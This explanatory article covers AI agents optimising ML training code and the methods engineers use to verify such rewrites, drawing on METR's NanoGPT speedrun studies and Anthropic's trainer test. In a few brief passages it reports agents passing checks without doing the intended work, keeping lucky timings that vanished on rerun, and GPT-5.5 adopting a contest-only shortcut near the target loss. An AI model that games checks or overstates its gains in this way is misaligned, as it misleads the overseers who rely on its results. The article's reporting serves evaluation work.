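# Verifying AI-written optimisations of machine learning training code

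## What does it mean to optimise training code?

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a long chain of arithmetic. The result depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large language model has billions of them. Training code is the program that finds good values for the weights. It repeatedly feeds data to the model, measures the model's error and adjusts the weights, often on many processors for weeks. Optimising training code means rewriting it so that the run finishes sooner and the resulting model is no worse. Engineers have long done this by hand, and AI systems now do it too. Whoever writes the new code, it has to be checked, because faulty code can run to the end without crashing and produce a model somewhat worse than it should have been.

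How hard an optimisation is to check depends on whether it is meant to change the weight updates. A behaviour-preserving optimisation should produce the same updates as before, apart from rounding, so an engineer can run the old and new code on a small case and compare the results. A dynamics-changing one alters the updates, and therefore how the model learns, so the engineer can no longer check the new code by whether its results match the old code's.

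### One training step

A step begins with a batch, a sample of the training data. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open-source book about training on clusters of GPUs (the graphics processors that do most of this work), gives a typical batch size of 4 to 60 million tokens for recent models. In the forward pass, the code runs the batch through the model layer by layer, mostly by multiplying large matrices, and predicts each next token. It then calculates the loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions were from the actual text. The backward pass works from the loss back through the layers to calculate the gradient, which gives the amount the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Finally, the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, uses the gradient to move each weight a small distance in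 a direction that should lower the loss. The next step repeats this with a new batch.

Training on one processor would take far too long, so many processors share the work. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each processor holds a full copy of the weights and calculates a gradient from its own slice of the batch. The processors then combine their gradients over the network, an operation called an all-reduce, so that every copy of the model receives the same update.

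A processor can save time by sending the gradients of one layer while it calculates those of the next. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* estimates that the time for a layer is then roughly the longer of its calculating time and its communicating time. A smaller slice takes less time to calculate but just as long to communicate, because the gradient has one entry per weight however few tokens went into it. For Google's TPU v5p chip, the chapter divides calculating speed (4.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second) by network speed (1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> bytes per second) to get a threshold of about 2,550 tokens per chip. Below that, the chip has to wait for the network.

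Some model designs need far more traffic between GPUs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, which sit on different GPUs. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, the GPUs exchange data at every mixture-of-experts layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, and this traffic can grow until adding GPUs no longer increases throughput.

### Two factors, and two ways to measure speed

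The length of a run is a product:

total training time = number of steps × time per step

The batch sizes in *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* illustrate the first factor. Meta's Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or roughly 350,000 steps. If each step took, say, ten seconds, the run would last about 40 days, and a rewrite that saved one second per step would shorten it by about four days.

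Most engineering work aims to reduce the time per step, through faster kernels (small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a processor), less waiting for data, or more overlap between communication and calculation. A better optimiser reduces the number of steps needed to reach the same loss. Batch size affects both factors. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps needed to get through the same data, but doubles the work in each step. Beyond some batch size, the gradient already has almost no noise, so the extra tokens contribute little to learning.

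Throughput and time to target are separate measures of speed. Throughput is the amount of training data the code processes per second, and it can be measured in a few minutes. Time to target is the wall-clock time the run needs to reach a fixed loss. A behaviour-preserving optimisation doesn't change the number of steps needed, so a gain in throughput shortens time to target. A dynamics-changing optimisation can change the number of steps, so throughput can rise without time to target falling.

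A throughput benchmark would not show, for example, that one number format needs more training tokens than another to reach the same loss. MXFP4 and NVFP4 both store numbers in about 4 bits each, instead of the common 16. NVIDIA reports an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens in which MXFP4 needed about 36% more tokens to match the final loss of NVFP4. (NVFP4 is NVIDIA's own format, so the company has a stake in the comparison.) If that figure is right, MXFP4 code would have to process tokens about 36% faster than NVFP4 code to reach the same loss in the same time.

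The number of operations is also a poor guide to speed. Recomputation, a common technique, discards intermediate results during the forward pass and calculates them again in the backward pass. This adds arithmetic, but *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* finds that it is often faster overall because a GPU takes longer to fetch numbers from memory than to recalculate them.

### Same arithmetic, same mathematics, different mathematics

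Some optimisations don't change the training calculations or their order. For example, if the GPUs sit idle at the start of each step while a batch loads from disk, the code can be changed to load that batch in the background during the previous step. If the old code gives the same result every time it runs, the new code must produce the same weights, down to the last bit, after any number of steps, and any difference means the rewrite has a mistake.

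Even this kind of rewrite can change the order of the data. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that in conventional data loaders, changing the number of data-parallel workers changes which examples land in which batch. Their own loader defines the training data as one fixed stream, from which each processor takes its share. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a loader for PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, that similarly guarantees identical batches across different numbers of GPUs, as long as the data recipe stays fixed. Without such a guarantee, a rewrite of the loader meant only to improve speed may also reshuffle the data. The reshuffle may well be harmless, but it changes the weight updates, so a bitwise comparison will fail.

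A larger class of rewrites keeps the mathematics and changes the rounding. A fused kernel merges several operations into one program, so that intermediate results don't have to be written to the GPU's main memory and read back. Gradient accumulation saves memory by cutting a batch into smaller pieces, running them one after another and averaging their gradients. The last digits of the results differ because the new code adds numbers in another order or rounds in other places. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that the library does not guarantee bitwise identical results for mathematically identical computations. For example, when a stack of matrices is multiplied in one call, the first product may differ slightly from the same product done alone. "Correct" can therefore only mean agreement, up to rounding error, with a reference implementation, the slower code that engineers already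 trust. Testers have to decide how large a difference they will accept, a limit called the tolerance.

Rewrites that leave the arithmetic unchanged or alter only the rounding are behaviour-preserving. Rewrites that change the mathematics, such as a new optimiser, a different batch size, fewer bits per number or a changed architecture, are dynamics-changing. A dynamics-changing rewrite is correct if it meets two requirements. First, the code must implement the new method as its author designed it, which can be checked against a slow, plain version of that method. Second, the model must still learn as well, so that it reaches the target loss in less time. This can only be tested with training runs, and even bug-free code can fail it.

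Reducing numerical precision is hard to classify as either a rounding difference or a change to the mathematics. Recent NVIDIA GPUs offer a mode called TF32, which reads only the first 10 bits of the fraction in each 32-bit input. According to PyTorch, most networks converge just as they do at full precision, but PyTorch still leaves the mode off by default for matrix multiplication. Nobody can tell from the formula whether the rounding is coarse enough to affect learning, so it seems safer to treat reduced precision as a change to the training dynamics until training runs have shown otherwise.

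### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, such as 99,999,992, 100,000,000 and 100,000,008. Results in between are rounded, so two sums that are equal in exact arithmetic can give different answers.

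- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0. The exact result of the first addition, 100,000,001, does not exist in the format, so the processor rounds it back to 100,000,000, and the 1 is lost.
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

Neither program has a bug. Rounding changed the first sum by only one part in a hundred million, but the subtraction then cancelled everything except the part that rounding had removed.

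Training consists largely of long sums. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and each weight's gradient is a sum of contributions from every token in the batch. Processors cut these sums into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and combine the partial results. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cuts depend on how many GPUs share the work and on how each kernel divides its share among the parts of one GPU. Changing either changes the order of the additions. Results can also differ because hardware can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* as one instruction that rounds once or as two that round twice, and Donaghy and colleagues note that compilers choose differently on different machines.

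GPU threads finish in a random order, but this usually doesn't make results vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this by multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and getting results that are identical to the last bit, because the kernel adds in parallel but in a fixed order. Results vary from run to run where a kernel uses atomic additions, in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive. An important case listed in PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) is FlashAttention, a fused kernel for the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Its forward pass is deterministic, but its backward pass is nondeterministic by default. Autotuning is another source of variation. A library times several kernels and picks the fastest, but it may pick a different one next time because the timings are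 noisy.

### Seeds, and code that does not repeat itself

Some randomness in training is deliberate, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices so that a second run can repeat them. It does not fix the order of additions, and Donaghy and colleagues point out that the same seed produces a different random sequence on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.

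AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chip maker's training software, therefore treats seeded runs and bitwise-deterministic runs as separate goals. To make runs bitwise deterministic, an engineer must also forbid atomic additions, switch off autotuning, and generally keep the number of GPUs, the division of work and the library versions constant. This is easy to get wrong. When AMD tested an implementation of the language model DeepSeek-V4, it found that the software's two determinism switches did not affect kernels written specially for that model. Two of those code paths caused otherwise identical runs to give different results, both only in the backward pass.

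Determinism also reduces speed, though estimates of how much vary widely. *DASH* (2026), a paper on scheduling the attention calculation, puts the loss of throughput at up to 37.9%. AMD recommends its deterministic mode for debugging and validation but advises against it in production. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), however, reports deterministic training kernels with minimal overhead, so much of the slowdown probably depends on how much work has gone into the kernels. Determinism makes it easier to check a rewrite, because a bitwise comparison with the new code is meaningless if the old code gives different results from one run to the next.

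### Why two correct programs drift apart

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Suppose a new kernel changes the last digit of one gradient. The updated weight then differs in its last digit, the next forward pass gives slightly different predictions, and the next gradient differs in many places. Nothing in the training process returns the weights to the values they would have had with the original kernel.

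Rhyner and colleagues show this with a real model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which has about 8 billion weights. They split it across four GPUs instead of two and changed nothing else. Some of its next-token predictions changed before training began, and the two set-ups had different losses during training. Repeating the run on two GPUs reproduced it bit for bit, so the whole difference came from how the work was divided. With MXFP4 numbers, 18 times as many predictions changed as with BF16, a common 16-bit format, so code that uses few bits is harder to check by comparing results.

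Very small differences can change which solution training reaches. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with every other source of randomness fixed. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. The solutions were different in the sense that the loss rises along the straight line between the two final sets of weights, so a blend of the two models is worse than either model. According to work by Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), even a one-bit change in the initial weights leads to a very different final model.

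The effect fades quickly as training goes on. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the copies does not grow exponentially, whereas in a textbook chaotic system it would. They trained the networks until they reached a similar level of performance, so their results describe two roughly equal models with different weights.

Different final weights are therefore not evidence of a mistake when a rewrite changes only the rounding. An engineer can compare single operations or a few early steps, before the drift has built up, or compare the loss curves of whole runs and check whether the gap is larger than the gap between two seeds of the old code. Comparing loss curves can miss mistakes, because the effect of a faulty rewrite may be smaller than the variation between seeds. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes bugs and hardware glitches in large training runs that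 silently corrupt the computation and are noticed only much later. Developers then often compare the loss with that of another run, but it is too noisy to show where the two runs diverged.

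## How much faster can AI systems make training code?

The speed-up depends mainly on how slow the code was to begin with. On one small training program, Anthropic's recent models average speed-ups of nearly 70×. On another, which volunteers had already made about 30 times faster, the best agent in a 2026 test improved the speed by roughly 1.5% with a budget of up to $10,000.

### The agent's loop

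An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files, run commands and read the output. To speed up a training program, it typically works in a loop:

1. It reads the code and the rules of the task, such as the tests the code must pass or the loss it must reach.
2. It profiles the program, which means running a few training steps and recording how long each operation takes.
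3. It picks something slow and edits the code.
4. It runs the tests. If the new code crashes or fails, the agent repairs it or gives up on the idea.
5. It times the new version, preferably more than once, because timings are noisy.
6. It keeps the edit if the program got faster and otherwise goes back to the previous version. Then it profiles again, since the slowest part is now often a different one.

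METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes one successful pass through this loop. While working to speed up a small training program, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used step times in the program's training logs to trace some of the delay to the code that prepares the data on the CPU. It rewrote that code to copy documents one by one into memory buffers reserved in advance, and the run became about 0.4% faster.

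The loop works well when each trial is quick and takes little compute. That training program finishes in under two minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of variants, which isn't feasible for a run that takes weeks on thousands of GPUs.

### Anthropic's recurring test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company has used to compare its models. Each model receives code that trains a small language model using only CPUs, and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The score is the average speed-up over the starting code. Claude Opus 4 scored about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview scored about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

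Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives scores for newer models and introduces a harder version of the test.

| Model | Original test | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 3× | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.67× | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 52× | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.61× | 8.36× |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.54× | 14.19× |

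The size of each multiple in the table depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic writes that it "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". The company considers comparisons between successive models, and between models and a human on the same task, more informative.

Another task in the same set of tests shows how arbitrary the multiples are. The model has to speed up a single kernel, and Anthropic equates a 200× speed-up with eight hours of human work. For the language-model trainer, eight hours corresponds to a 4× speed-up. The human is presumably equally skilled at both tasks, so most of the difference must come from the starting code.

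The kernel task also shows why nobody can convert 70× into human hours by extrapolation. Anthropic estimates that a person needs 40 hours to reach a 300× kernel speed-up, so going from 200× to 300× takes four times as long as reaching 200×. For the trainer, Anthropic publishes a human time only for a 4× speed-up. A person might need weeks to reach 70×, or might never reach it.

For the harder version, Anthropic replaced the starting code with already optimised code and made the prompt neutral. Opus 5's speedup dropped from 68.54× to 14.19×. Both changes could have contributed to the drop, although the better starting code is the obvious explanation. A further 14× is still a lot, and it suggests that the "optimised" code was far from the limit of the hardware. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are nearly level on the original version, but on the harder version Opus 5's speedup is 1.7 times as large as Mythos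 5's.

All of these scores are valid only if code that passes the checks does the same work as the original, but an agent can sometimes pass a check without doing that work.

Anthropic has since stopped relying on the test. It used to run such tasks to rule out dangerous research ability, reasoning that a model that failed them could not accelerate AI research much. Recent models beat the highest human thresholds on nearly all of them, so the tasks can no longer rule out that ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the company did not run the automated tasks for Mythos 5.1. It relies most on what its staff see in daily use, where the model does not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. To judge the pace of its AI progress, Anthropic uses an index of its models' capabilities and internal measures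 of research acceleration. It sees no sign of further acceleration in the index, and the internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI. This is at least consistent with the warning about the multiples, since a model can make a small trainer 70 times faster without doubling a laboratory's pace of progress.

### A contest with little slack left

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants must use eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs and reach a loss of 3.28 on a held-out sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The original model was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, but contestants may change the architecture, the optimiser, the kernels and almost anything else. The contest measures the time taken to reach the target loss, so optimisations that change the training dynamics also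 count, provided that repeated runs show the new code reaches the target.

In April 2026, METR published a history of the contest. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speed-up. METR used an AI coding tool to help classify the records by how original they were, so the categories are matters of judgement. Most of the gain came from known techniques:

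- Ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster.
- Ideas that they adapted from earlier work contributed a factor of 3.0.
- Ideas that they invented for the contest contributed a factor of 1.6.

These factors multiply to roughly 31×. One record, for example, made training 30% faster, largely by moving to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool for writing attention kernels. The invented ideas include Muon, an optimiser that developers of much larger models later adopted.

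Human engineers, too, speed up slow code by large multiples but fast code by only small percentages. METR later estimated that a 1% improvement cost around $200 of human labour in the first 18 or so records, when contributors were mostly importing what researchers elsewhere had already worked out, and about $2,500 after that. The later records together cut the training time by a further 57%, but no single one contributed more than 8%.

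### Repeating the records, then beating them

The first systematic attempt to run agents on the speedrun asked them only to repeat what humans had done. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the contest's early history into 19 tasks. In each one, the agent starts from the code of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The score is the share of the human improvement that it recovers:

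share recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) ÷ (old record's time − new record's time)

Suppose the old record took 300 seconds and the new one 280. An agent that got the time down to 292 seconds would have recovered 8 of the 20 seconds, or 40%.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each agent could generate up to 20 versions of the code per task. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the human improvement on average. The researchers then told the agents what the human had changed, using pseudocode (an outline of the new code in near-English), a written description or a short paper. The best agent, built on o3-mini, recovered 46% of the improvement when it had all three.

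These agents often could not implement an idea even after it was explained to them, so a lack of ideas was not their only problem. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with one hint than with none, probably because it attempted the complicated change and introduced bugs, whereas without a hint it often left the code mostly unchanged. For one record that depended on FlexAttention, adding the tool's documentation to the prompt made the results slightly worse.

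Errors also accumulated in a further experiment, where an o3-mini agent had to build each record on its own previous attempt instead of on the human code. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

These results are old, but rerunning the benchmark today would not settle much. When METR asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 about the contest, both could name specific records within the benchmark's range. In METR's own trial, which started from an early record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and did so. An agent that remembers an improvement may still show some skill in implementing it, but its score is weak evidence of whether it could have found the improvement itself.

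New records avoid this problem, and AI systems have helped to set a few. METR's April history lists four, from late 2025 and early 2026, that the contest credits jointly to an AI agent and a human:

- Hiverge improved the way the GPUs share the work, along with part of the model's architecture.
- Locus merged several operations of the loss calculation into one kernel.
- Aster improved the way a kernel reads and writes memory.
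- Station changed the learning-rate schedule and trained on shorter sequences at first. It also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug that human contributors had missed for months.

METR rates all four ideas as shallow or moderate, though it says recent human records are similar. A bigger problem is that the record list includes only successes. METR doesn't know how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used, or how closely people directed them. The four joint records therefore show that agents can contribute, but not whether they are worth their cost.

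### What a 1% improvement costs

METR's July 2026 study tries to assess cost by comparing what a dollar buys when spent on an agent with what it buys when spent on a person.

The human figure comes mostly from two prolific contributors. They estimated that six of their records, worth 9.8% in total, took them 142 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then scaled the estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, 16 hours comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

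METR calls the figure very uncertain, and it could easily be too low. One of the two contributors said he spent roughly another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours METR counts for an average record, so including it would roughly double the time counted for his work. The estimate also leaves out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

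METR started the agents from record 78, which trains the model in about 86 seconds. It gave each of six models access to 32 H100 GPUs and up to $10,000 for a run of up to five days. The budget covered the model's own usage and the GPU time for its experiments, which took 70 to 90% of the money in most runs. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful because the agents had the GPUs available all the time and ran more experiments than they needed.

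Every agent appeared to make progress. METR then reran each reported improvement at least 40 times, and the gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, vanished. Their agents had been selecting lucky timings. If an agent times a hundred equally fast versions a few times each and keeps the fastest, it will keep one that looked faster by chance. The newer models' gains shrank but did not disappear. Claude Opus 4.8's code was about 1.5% faster than the starting record, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster.

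METR summarises each result as an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is better value, and above it the human is. This assumes that the agent runs out of ideas sooner than the human does, which is what the curves look like so far. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. However, these figures move a great deal with the assumed price of human work:

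| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8 was good value over its whole run if human work costs four times METR's estimate, but only for little more than the first $100 of spending if human work costs less than half that estimate. The measured speed-ups of 1.5% and 1% are more reliable because they don't depend on the cost of human work.

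METR also asked the maintainer of the contest to review the agents' ideas. He would accept about 70% of them, but those account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data loading and Opus 4.8's largest improvement, which shortened the training schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390 and gave more of those steps to the final stage, where the model trains on longer texts.

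The maintainer would reject other changes because they only suit this contest. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating a large part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This saves a little time when the only goal is to reach a loss of 3.28, but it is of little use to somebody who wants a good model. The agents put most of their effort into adjusting numerical settings, and GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

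METR concludes that autonomous agents have so far had minimal effect on progress in the speedrun. That seems right for the models it tested, but METR measured agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone. Newer models may also be considerably stronger. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR tested it on a limited-budget version of the speedrun and found it markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The account of this test in Anthropic's September card gives no figures, and METR considers it plausible that the models' training specifically targeted tasks of this kind.

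### From a faster kernel to a faster run

The speedrun times the whole training run. Many reported successes concern a single kernel, and a large speed-up there can mean very little for the run. If a kernel takes a fraction *p* of each step and becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up of the step = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a kernel uses 20% of the step time, doubling its speed cuts the step to 90% of its old time, which makes the step 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 times faster. Even an infinitely fast kernel would make the step only 1.25 times faster, because the other 80% would take as long as before. Opus 5's best result on Anthropic's kernel task was a 449× speedup. The same speedup on a kernel with a 20% share would make the step about 1.25 times faster.

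Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The formula assumes that the operations run one after another. If the GPUs calculate while they exchange data, and the exchange takes longer than the calculation, a faster kernel doesn't shorten the training step, because the GPUs still have to wait for the exchange to finish.

The law also applies to Anthropic's trainer, where the speed-up is measured over the whole program. After a 68.54× speed-up, the program takes about 1.5% of its original time. Any part that originally took longer than that must have become faster, so the starting code must have been slow nearly everywhere. Production training code is unlikely to be like that, because engineers have usually already worked on the parts that take the most time.

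Anthropic sees the same effect internally. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and human code review has become a new bottleneck that limits the gain from writing code faster.

### Production systems

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that Google's AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used in training the company's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and bases further proposals on the best ones. It found a better way to divide up the matrices, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

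The two numbers are consistent if the kernel took only about 5% of the training time. For a large model, 1% is still a lot of computing, and Google can reuse the better kernel in later runs. But METR points out that developers tend to report successes, which makes it hard to generalise from such cases or to compare them with the human effort behind the rest of the system.

Another way to save time is to change the sharding, which is how a large run divides its work among chips. Engineers can give each group of chips different data, a different part of the model, or a different part of each long text. The best combination depends on the model and the hardware, and finding it usually takes a lot of trial and error.

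*ASAP* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents that Google researchers built to speed up training code. One agent reads the profile of an existing run and identifies whether calculation, memory or communication is slowing it down. Another searches a database of past optimisations for similar cases, consults a technical guide, and proposes three new ways to divide the work. The system does not test or time its proposals, so an engineer has to review or run them.

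The researchers tested ASAP on three training jobs that human engineers had already improved. Its main proposal matched the engineers' solution in all three cases.

| Chips | Bottleneck | Main change | Gain with the engineers' solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 TPU v5p | calculation | twice as many groups with different data, texts split 4 ways instead of 8 | computing time down 28% |
| 16 TPU v6e | memory | model split 4 ways instead of copied, texts no longer split | 1.43× throughput |
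| 256 TPU v5e | communication | model split 2 ways instead of 4, twice as many groups with different data | 2.58× throughput, with a larger batch |

The job on 512 chips shows why an engineer would consider changing the sharding. According to ASAP's analysis, the five most time-consuming operations together took less than 3% of the total time. By the share-of-time formula, making all five infinitely fast would have sped up the run by about 3% at most. Dividing the work differently among the chips affected many operations at once and cut the computing time by 28%.

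Engineers had found all of these gains first, so ASAP shouldn't be credited with them. The solution for the 512 chips was in the database that the agent searched. The other two were not, so the agent worked those out from general principles and the profile. Three matches are encouraging, but the researchers don't show what ASAP would do on a job that nobody has solved, where an engineer would most want help.

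The largest of the three gains, 2.58×, combines the new sharding with a larger batch, which is a dynamics-changing optimisation. Ding and colleagues report throughput for this job and not the time taken to reach a target, so training time may fall by less than a factor of 2.58.

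## How do small tests show that faster code still computes the same thing?

To test a behaviour-preserving rewrite, an engineer has to show that the new code computes the same update as the old code from the same weights and batch, apart from rounding. This doesn't require a full training run, because engineers can compare one operation, then its gradients, then one whole update, then a few hundred steps. Each test takes longer than the one before and covers more of the program, but is less useful for locating a fault. An agent that tries hundreds of edits can run the first test on every edit and the last one only on edits worth keeping.

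### One operation, and how close is close enough

The fastest test runs a single operation, such as a fused attention kernel, and compares its output with that of a reference implementation. It usually takes less than a second, and a failure identifies the faulty kernel. This test finds wrong formulas, missing terms and off-by-one indices, but it can't find mistakes in the backward pass or in how operations are combined.

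Two correct kernels usually differ in their last digits, so the test needs a tolerance. The usual rule accepts each entry of the output if

|new − reference| ≤ *a* + *r* × |reference|

where *a* is the absolute tolerance and *r* the relative tolerance. PyTorch and the numerical library NumPy both offer this rule as a function called `allclose`. With *a* and *r* both set to 0.001, an entry whose reference value is 200 may be off by 0.201, and an entry whose reference value is 0 may be off by 0.001. The relative part allows for the fact that larger numbers have larger rounding errors. The absolute part is needed because a sum of large positive and negative terms can come out close to zero and still carry the rounding errors of the large terms.

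The absolute tolerance has to suit the size of the numbers. In a large model, a single gradient entry can be smaller than a millionth. If all the entries are that small, a kernel that returned only zeros would pass with *a* = 0.001.

It's better to measure ordinary rounding error than to guess at it, so the engineer does the calculation a third time in 64-bit floating point, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, and treats the result as the true answer. Suppose the old kernel's largest error against this reference is 0.004 and the new kernel's is 0.005. The new kernel then rounds about as well as the old one, even though the two may differ by up to 0.009. If the new kernel's largest error were 0.04, the engineer would have to look for a fault, or at least justify the loss of precision. Comparing the two kernels directly would not show which was less accurate. The new one may be more accurate,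 because a fused kernel can keep intermediate results at higher precision.

Even when every entry is within the tolerance, the code may have a fault if nearly all the errors have the same sign. Rounding errors usually fall on both sides of the true value.

### Gradients

A fast kernel often has separate code for its backward pass, so its gradients can be wrong even when its output is right. If the reference is an ordinary PyTorch program, PyTorch derives the reference gradients automatically, and the engineer can compare the kernel's gradients with them using the same tolerance rule.

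An engineer who has no trusted gradient can estimate one by moving a weight slightly up and down and seeing how much the loss changes. This is a finite-difference check:

gradient for weight *w* ≈ (*L*(*w* + *h*) − *L*(*w* − *h*)) ÷ 2*h*

Here *L*(*w*) is the loss with all other weights held fixed, and *h* is a small number. For *L*(*w*) = *w*³ at *w* = 2, the exact gradient is 12. With *h* = 0.01, the formula gives (8.120601 − 7.880599) ÷ 0.02 = 12.0001.

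A smaller *h* improves the estimate only up to a point. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2 + 0.00000001 rounds to 2, so with that *h* the two losses are identical and the formula gives 0. Engineers therefore do this check in 64-bit arithmetic. Kernels written for 16-bit numbers usually can't run in 64 bits, so engineers check a plain reference implementation in 64 bits and then compare the kernel's gradients with the reference's.

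The formula needs two forward passes for every weight, which is hopeless for a model with billions of them. One solution is to test a tiny model. Another is to move all the weights at once in a random direction *v*:

(*L*(*w* + *hv*) − *L*(*w* − *hv*)) ÷ 2*h* ≈ *g*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + …

The right-hand side is the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of *v*. Two forward passes are then enough to check the gradient for every weight at once. Errors in the gradients for different weights could cancel in one direction, so it's worth trying several.

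A finite-difference check confirms only that the gradient is correct for the loss the code computes, so code that computes the wrong loss but differentiates it correctly will still pass.

### One whole update

The next test gives both programs the same weights and the same batch, runs each for one training step, and compares every weight afterwards. This also tests the optimiser and the code that combines gradients from different processors. It can reveal a layer that the optimiser skips or a learning rate that is too high.

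This test can miss wrong gradients if it uses the training run's learning-rate schedule from the beginning. Many runs raise the learning rate gradually from zero, so the first step may leave the weights unchanged in both programs, and the weights will then match however wrong the gradients are.

Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, causes a subtler problem because it divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of that entry's size. On the first step, the estimate depends only on the current entry, so nearly every weight moves up or down by about the learning rate. A gradient ten times too large therefore gives almost the same update as a correct one. A correct program can also look faulty, because rounding can change the sign of a gradient entry that is very close to zero, which moves its weight in the other direction.

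The engineer should therefore compare the gradients and Adam's stored estimates as well as the weights, and run a few training steps instead of one. The extra steps also expose code that fails to clear the gradients after each update. This mistake doesn't affect the first step, which has no earlier gradients to clear.

### A few hundred steps

The most compute-intensive of these tests is to train with both programs for a few hundred steps and compare the loss curves. It can reveal faults that take time to appear, such as a data loader that starts repeating batches or a small error that builds up from step to step.

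Both programs should use the same seed and train on the same data in the same order. Some batches are harder to predict, so the loss might jump by 0.1 from one step to the next. If both programs process the hard batch at the same step, subtracting one loss curve from the other removes most of the jump. The engineer can then see a steady gap of 0.005, which would be hidden by noise if the two runs used different data.

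Rounding differences grow during training, so even correct programs won't have identical curves. The engineer can find out how large a gap rounding can cause by making a harmless change to the old code, such as adding the gradients in another order, and comparing the new curve with the original.

A test of several hundred steps covers only a tiny part of a run that may last hundreds of thousands. It can't check later stages of training, and it may miss the rare inputs that trigger a fault. If the old code has the same fault as the new code, comparing them won't reveal it.

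### When to demand identical bits

Most optimised kernels reorder the arithmetic. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) write in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that the outputs of optimised kernels are almost never bitwise equal to those of the reference.

An engineer can require the new code's outputs to match the old code's bit for bit if both do the same arithmetic in the same order and the old code gives identical results on every run. This covers changes to how a program loads batches, reuses memory or writes logs, as well as operations that only copy or select numbers, since these involve no rounding. For example, GPT-5.5's faster data preparation for the NanoGPT speedrun should give exactly the same batches as the old code if the order of the documents hasn't changed. An exact match is a very strong test because it has no tolerance that could let a small fault pass.

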